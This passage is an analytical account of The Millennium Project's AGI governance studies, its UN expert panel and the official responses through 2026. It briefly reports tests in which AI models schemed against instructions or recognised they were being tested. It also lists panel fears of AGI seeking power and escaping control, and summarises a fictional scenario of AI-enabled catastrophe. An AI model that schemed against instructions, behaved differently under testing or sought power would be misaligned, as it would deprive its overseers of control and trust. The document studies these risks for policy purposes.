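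One of the remaining models would place the most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for all treaty members. The other would divide a UN AI agency into one section for narrow AI and one for AGI.

| Model | Answers | High or very high (published, %) | Low or very low (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution with narrow AI | 179 | 51 | 20 |
| UN AGI Agency with other bodies | 184 | 47 | 24 |
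| Decentralised AGI without an owner | 187 | 45 | 25 |
| Chips in supervised centres | 180 | 42 | 36 |
| UN agency with two divisions | 190 | 41 | 26 |

The published shares for the top two models are slightly too high because the Project added percentages it had already rounded. The raw counts give 50.3 per cent (90 of 179) and 46.2 per cent (85 of 184).

This ranking means little. If the panel were a random sample, each share would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level. The top and bottom models are 9.2 points apart, but the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so chance could explain it. Models next to each other in the ranking differ by at most about 4 points. A test on individual answers might be more sensitive, since many of the same people rated several models, but no calculation can correct for the fact that the panel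 was not a random sample.

The low ratings are more informative. About 36 per cent of respondents thought the chip centres would be ineffective, compared with 20 per cent for the TransInstitution. This 16-point gap is well beyond the margin of error of about 9 points. Critics of the centres expected them to remove the profit motive, attract hackers and leave non-members free to build AGI unsupervised.

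The models are also not mutually exclusive, since a UN agency could have two divisions and still share tasks with other bodies. Several people who commented on decentralised AGI said that it would happen anyway, which is a forecast, not a judgement that it would work. One sympathetic panellist compared the TransInstitution's staff to a single person responsible for all the world's air traffic control. Another panellist doubted that narrow AI could recognise when an AGI had violated an ethical principle.

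### The 2025 book

De Gruyter published the first two phases in 2025 as *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, with Glenn as author. The publisher describes the panel as "300 AGI experts", though the Project had deliberately widened it to include diplomats, ethicists and futurists. Wood called the book groundbreaking in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (2025), but in the same sentence he described Glenn as a friend and colleague.

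The book adds a discussion of how a UN AGI Agency might work and returns to the actions from the earlier study of work. It also reprints the self-actualization scenario, with a new subtitle that describes it as "Made Possible by AGI". The subtitle fits the 2019 text, but Glenn left out the other two scenarios, so readers see only the future in which AGI turns out well.

### Phase 3: five scenarios to 2035

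The Millennium Project (2024) announced first drafts of five scenarios in July 2024, written by Goertzel, Glenn, David Wood of the UK Node, Mariana Todorova of the Bulgaria Node and José Cordeiro of the Venezuela Node. All but Goertzel hold posts in the Project, and his company was the example for one of the five models. The 169-page final report, *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, came out on 15 August 2026.

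The Project's public summaries give only a title and a short phrase for each scenario, without matching them to authors. The decisions on which the stories turn are therefore partly a matter of inference:

- *Humanity Gets Lucky* is about international cooperation, and so about whether rivals agree on rules before AGI arrives. The title suggests that cooperation alone may not be enough.
- *ASI Awakens* has decentralised development. The choice is whether to let AGI grow without a central owner or regulator.
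- *Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister* concerns changing institutions and rights, which raises the question of whether to admit AI to political life.
- *UN AGI Governance* describes a UN-led system on several levels. Governments must decide how much authority to give it.
- *Too Little, Too Late* is a story of institutional failure, in which leaders must decide whether to act on warnings.

The last of these probably began with an earlier text, a scenario of failed governance that Wood (2024) published in *Dateline*. Its first chapter is called "Too little, too late". An isolated AI looks back from 1 January 2036 on how humanity died out. In 2028, an anti-technology group uses a hacked AI to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people. A year later, a religious movement guided by an AI almost starts a nuclear war. Campaigners treat the near miss as a reason for new safeguards, but the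 developers who most want superintelligence conclude that they must build it before someone worse does, and they drop their remaining precautions. Extreme weather, biological attacks and malware follow, and nuclear weapons launch unexpectedly.

Before the end, a coalition wins pledges much like those the Project recommends, including independent licensing and remote shutdown. The pledges fail because secretive developers with far more money never join. The panel's worry about secret development is thus central to Wood's plot. In Wood's view, one of humanity's mistakes was having separate groups handle the safety of narrow and general AI, which is an argument against a UN agency with two divisions. So many disasters coincide in the story that readers cannot tell which safeguard would have mattered most, but its explanation of why a voluntary coalition fails does not depend on the more lurid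 events.

### Testing the forecast of AGI

In 2023 The Millennium Project wrote that AGI could arrive in less than ten years. By April 2024 it was reporting that many AGI experts believed AGI could exist in "3-5 years", or between spring 2027 and spring 2029. None of the twelve survey questions asked for a date, so this estimate was not a survey result. Several Phase 1 contributors had expected AGI to take longer.

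At the end of 2026 that window has not opened, but people already dispute whether AGI has arrived. The Project treats it as still to come. Its August 2026 press release mentions AI systems more capable than people "within the next few years", and *AGI Impacts on Social Coherence by 2035*, its page on the follow-up study, refers to "near-future AGI".

The Project's definition does not settle the dispute. The 2024 report gives the example of an AI that can pursue an objective by querying data sources, telephoning people and rewriting its own code to gain new abilities. Agents in 2026 can do the first two, and they can write themselves new tools. Whether this counts as rewriting their own code is debatable, because they change the software around the model but do not normally retrain the model itself. Someone who accepts new tools as enough, and who judges by programming or mathematics, can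 reasonably say that AGI is here and that the forecast was slightly too cautious, while someone who requires lasting learning from experience, or human-level ability in nearly every field, can say that it is not.

The survey classed "frontier models", the most advanced systems of the day, as narrow AI. If regulators kept that classification, a developer could avoid the AGI licence by describing each new system as another frontier model.

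## What governments and the United Nations did with the recommendations

No government or UN body appears to have adopted a rule or created an institution because of either study, though the Project did get a hearing at the UN for its work on AGI. The Project has promoted both studies energetically, which makes their influence easy to overestimate. An official can receive a report, or take advice from its author, without changing anything. Governments were also drafting their own AI policies, so a policy that resembles one of the Project's proposals is evidence of influence only if a document or an official connects the two.

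### The study of work

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private German foundation, published results from the first Delphi on work in 2016 as *2050: Die Zukunft der Arbeit*. Cornelia Daheim of the Project's German Node co-wrote it. The Project published its 93 actions three years later, so this edition reported the panel's expectations about employment but not the final ratings of what governments should do.

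The Project says it also shared its results with government departments in over 50 countries. But no government appears to have credited the study when adopting a policy, and some similar policies came too early to count as results of it. Finland's basic income trial, for example, began two years before the final report.

Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, repeats the 2019 report's seven reasons why technological unemployment may be different this time.

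### Advice to Brussels, the UN and Washington

Glenn wrote a paper on AGI for the European Commission's research planning for 2025 to 2027. The UN has a copy, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, that still addresses the Commission, so he seems to have submitted the same text for the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that world leaders adopted in 2024. He argues that the "initial conditions" of AGI will influence whether superintelligence benefits humanity. His examples include continuous audits and an off switch that the AGI cannot disable. He wanted the Commission to support a list of such conditions, precise enough for outside auditors to check, and to involve audit firms in designing the software.

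The paper gave Glenn a way to contribute to official planning, but it could not include the AGI study's findings. It appears to date from soon after ChatGPT's release, before the Project's survey, and it raises questions that the Project later asked AI leaders.

In the compact, governments committed themselves to a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, these ideas came from the UN's advisory body on AI. None of the advisory body's seven recommendations, as listed by the OECD, is for an AGI agency, and the closest is for an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Glenn's submission had evidently not achieved its main aim. The terms of reference for his later UN panel described the compact and the advisory body as more concerned with narrower AI.

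*AGI Background*, The Millennium Project's US briefing sheet of June 2024, recommended a national licensing system for AGI. It also recommended that the United States back a UN resolution under which willing countries would draft a convention on AI, with separate sections for narrow and general AI. At the end of 2026, the United States has no licensing system for AGI, and the UN has no such convention.

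### The panel for the former presidents

In September 2024 the Project and two academic bodies sent Philémon Yang, the incoming president of the General Assembly, an open letter with 230 signatories asking him to convene a special session on AGI (Mindplex, *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, 2024). Another group, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), then called in its Seoul Declaration of 2024 for a panel of experts to advise the Assembly on AGI.

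The council is not an organ of the UN, despite its name. Its members are former presidents of the Assembly, and the current president belongs ex officio. Saint Lucia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine sought observer status for it in 2009. In their memorandum, *Observer status in the General Assembly for the Council of Presidents* (United Nations, 2009), they wrote that the council "operates as a think tank". Some delegations objected that it was not an intergovernmental organisation, and the three states withdrew the request, according to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. In April 2025 the council was still seeking observer status. It can help a report reach decision-makers, but it cannot commit any government. Some journalists missed the distinction, as in NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, which attributed the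 panel's warning to the United Nations itself.

The Millennium Project says the council asked Glenn to form and chair the panel because of the Project's study. The terms of reference make this plausible, since their definition of AGI is almost the Project's own, down to the ability to edit its code. Glenn's eight colleagues were:

- Yoshua Bengio (Canada), a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report
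- Stuart Russell (United Kingdom and United States), who had contributed to both the first phase and the survey
- Lan Xue (China), chair of the country's national expert committee on AI governance
- Jaan Tallinn (Estonia), a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, and a member of the UN's advisory body
- José Jaime Villalobos (Costa Rica), who leads the institute's work on multilateral governance
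- Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria), a former member of parliament and chair of the Project's Bulgaria Node
- Joon Ho Kwak (South Korea), a technical adviser to the Korean AI Safety Institute
- Renan Araujo (Brazil), a research manager at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

The nine members served in a personal capacity, so Lan Xue's membership did not commit China. Two of the nine, including Glenn, held posts in the Project, and two had ties to the Future of Life Institute, which had helped pay for the first phase. No member came from the leading companies trying to build AGI.

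The panel's terms of reference required it to stress the urgency of AGI and already described a special session of the Assembly as probably the fastest way to start a global conversation. The panel's call for a session therefore followed its brief, and its members' agreement adds little independent support for the idea.

The panel met online from January 2025 and gave the council an interim report in Bratislava in April. The United Nations' *Bratislava Declaration of the Council of Presidents* (2025) welcomed the interim report and asked the council's chairman to send the final one to the Assembly's president. Slovakia had the declaration circulated as an Assembly document, which a member state can do without a vote. The Project published the final report on 28 May 2025.

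### The panel's argument

All the panel's members thought AGI might arrive within the decade. They argued that work on national and international rules had to begin before anyone could be sure of the date, because such rules take years to set up. They also thought AGI differed in kind from existing AI because it could plan and carry out harmful actions by itself, while existing AI's risks come mainly from human misuse. They expected competition to push companies to put capability ahead of safety.

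The Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), sets out six dangers:

1. People may be unable to regain control once AGI is woven into infrastructure.
2. AGI could help states or terrorists to build weapons of mass destruction, and swarms of autonomous weapons could become a new class of them.
3. Attackers could use it against power grids, banks, hospitals and other critical systems.
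4. A few countries or companies could gain lasting economic and political dominance, with mass unemployment and perhaps war.
5. AGI could pursue goals of its own and seek power to achieve them, which threatens human survival.
6. Humanity could lose the benefits of well-managed AGI, such as medical advances and an end to poverty.

As evidence for the danger of losing control, the panel cites tests in which existing models schemed against their instructions or recognised that researchers were testing them. These tests show that models can behave this way in artificial settings, but not how likely a future system is to escape control. The panel's case for early action depends only on a serious possibility of escape and on institutions being slow to act. The sixth danger supports that case less strongly, because rules that delay AGI would also delay its benefits.

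The panel wanted the special session to consider four measures. A Global AGI Observatory would track research and warn member states early. An international system would collect best practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy. A framework convention would set shared aims, with detailed protocols to follow. It would sort AGI by level of risk, with responses ranging from standards and licences to joint research facilities, and define red lines for developers. Finally, the UN would study whether to create an AGI agency, perhaps modelled on the IAEA.

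The paragraph under the certification proposal's heading repeats an earlier one about the need for robust governance instead of explaining the proposal. The same mistake appears in the English text that Wood quoted on his blog, dw2, in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025). Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (2025), a later set of slides, gives the proposal's aim, which is to verify that an AGI shares human values, remains under control and does not deceive people, but he does not explain who would verify this or how.

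The panel asked for much less than the Project had requested after its survey. It left out audit software embedded in every AGI and mentioned licensing only as one possible part of the convention. It also asked for a study of a proposed agency before any decision to create it. These narrower proposals were easier for governments to accept but left questions about enforcement for later.

### Reactions at the UN

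In May 2025, The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) said that official UN briefings were likely within months. After visiting New York that September, Glenn wrote in *Mini Trip Report* (2025) that arrangements to brief member states were under way. He also attended a dinner with Annalena Baerbock, Yang's successor, where the guests discussed governing AGI, but he reported no commitment from her.

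The Project expected the Security Council to consider the report on 24 September, according to The Millennium Project's *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025). In his slides from that November, Glenn lists the Security Council's sessions on AI but does not say that anyone raised the report there. He also lists two official steps on AGI by other bodies. In September 2023, two months before the Project's survey opened, 70 parliamentary delegations and the Inter-Parliamentary Union agreed to cooperate on AGI rules. In June 2025, the OECD announced indicators of progress towards AGI, though Glenn does not say that the study prompted this.

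By March 2026 the promised briefing had evidently not taken place. In the *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* from the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with long-term global problems, more than thirty people asked the UN to distribute the report to member states and brief them on it. They also wanted a working group on AGI within the UN's new scientific panel. At least three of the signatories, including Glenn, held positions in the Project, so only some of the support came from outside it.

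Bengio co-chairs that scientific panel, which makes him the most direct link between Glenn's group and an official UN body. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn quotes Bengio as regretting that the panel had no working group on AGI. One group did study safety problems such as misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. But most members, Bengio said, worried more about present harms, inequality, human rights and concentrated power. They would mention deception by AI but not the loss of control that might follow. The resistance came from ordinary academics as well as members with ties to industry, so commercial interest cannot explain all of it.

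Many governments also had other priorities. When the Assembly created the scientific panel and the dialogue in August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, stressed fair access, sovereignty and help in building AI capacity. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed scientific independence. The UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, quotes neither of them on AGI.

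### The recommendations in December 2026

The table pairs each recommendation with the closest measure in place or under discussion. The last row comes from the Project's US briefing sheet, and the others come from the expert panel.

| Recommendation | Closest equivalent | Specific to AGI? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Assembly session on AGI | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026 | No | No |
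| Global AGI Observatory | UN scientific panel of 40 experts | No, though one group studies misalignment | No |
| Certification of AGI | UN call for common ways to evaluate AI | No | No |
| Framework convention on AGI | UN call for a global framework within a year | No | No |
| Feasibility study of an AGI agency | None announced | – | – |
| National licensing of AGI | Voluntary commitments by US companies | No | No |

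Governments had agreed in principle to the UN's scientific panel and dialogue before Glenn's expert panel first met, so neither can count as a response to its report. The scientific panel most resembles the proposed observatory. It briefed the Assembly in June 2026 and presented preliminary findings shortly before the Geneva meeting of 6 and 7 July. But its task is to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. It has no power to demand regular information about systems that companies have not released, which an early-warning service would need.

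António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has since moved closer to the idea of a convention. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that such a framework meant common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods of checking risks, and accountability for the companies (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

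In these accounts, Guterres speaks of frontier AI rather than AGI, and points to the UN's own panel and dialogue instead of Glenn's report. He can urge states to act but cannot bind them. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The Future of Life Institute is working on a draft treaty under Villalobos, which will have no legal force unless states adopt it.

In the United States, President Trump and a group of technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An audit is one step in the Project's proposed chain of approval, but under a voluntary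 agreement no regulator can withhold a licence from a company that fails it. The accord's name does not show that it deals with superintelligence in the Project's sense, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. The rules would very likely apply to an AGI sold in Europe, although the Project's briefing sheet dismissed the Act as a law about narrow AI. The Act does not require a licence for AGI, but it shows that governments can regulate some of the systems such a licence would cover without first agreeing on what AGI is.

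### Whether the UN should be at the centre

The expert panel argued that only the UN seemed well placed to include every country and reduce geopolitical divisions. In the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), Glenn added that the UN was built for problems that cross borders and need a coordinated response. Both are good reasons for the UN to host negotiations, but neither shows that it could run a system of control.

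The panel said that its framework must be enforceable but did not say who would enforce it. Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and a treaty binds only the countries that join. The Security Council can impose obligations, but the United States and China, home to the leading developers, can each veto them. In his paper for the Commission, Glenn imagined a treaty that authorised Interpol to freeze an unlicensed AGI immediately. Interpol coordinates national police forces but has none of its own, so it would need the country where the AGI was running to cooperate. Glenn's more practical answer is national licensing, in which governments do most of the enforcing, though this would work best in the countries that least need outside pressure.

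Glenn's own estimates support the objection that the UN is too slow. In the same paper, he wrote that a treaty and a governance system could take ten, twenty or more years. In November 2025 he told supporters, "We should get all this done in three years", or by late 2028. Six months later he expected AGI that can rewrite its own code to arrive in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031. He therefore wants a special session soon, and national laws that don't have to wait for a treaty. His impatience with the UN's scientific panel was less justified. In March 2026 he predicted that it would need a year to produce its first findings, but it presented preliminary ones less than four months later.

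Rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement harder, since each may fear that the other will use a pause to catch up. Glenn replies that the Cold War powers created the IAEA and nuclear treaties while they were still competing. The Assembly has also adopted an AI resolution proposed by each country, but these supported safe AI and international cooperation in general terms and did not require either country to give up an advantage. Di Berardo (2026) reports in *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* that Glenn also sees quiet moves towards an agreement between the two powers. Such a deal could be reached faster than a UN treaty and would cover most of the leading developers, but other countries would have little say in it.

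Supporters and critics of a UN-centred system both worry about concentrated power. The panel feared that without global rules, a few companies or states would control AGI. But an agency that could decide which AGIs may operate would also hold great power, and costly licences could protect the largest companies from competitors. The Project's answer is wide participation, through public consultations and discussions run by its Nodes. This could improve the rules, but it would not by itself restrain the officials who apply them. In one of the futures in Glenn's paper, the UN agency relies on its own AGI because nothing else can keep up with other AGIs, which would give whoever controlled it the kind of power the agency was meant to prevent.

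Wood supports the panel's recommendations but doubts that the Assembly will ever pay enough attention to AGI. He suggests that citizens press their foreign ministries to put AGI on the Assembly's agenda and to follow the debate with action.
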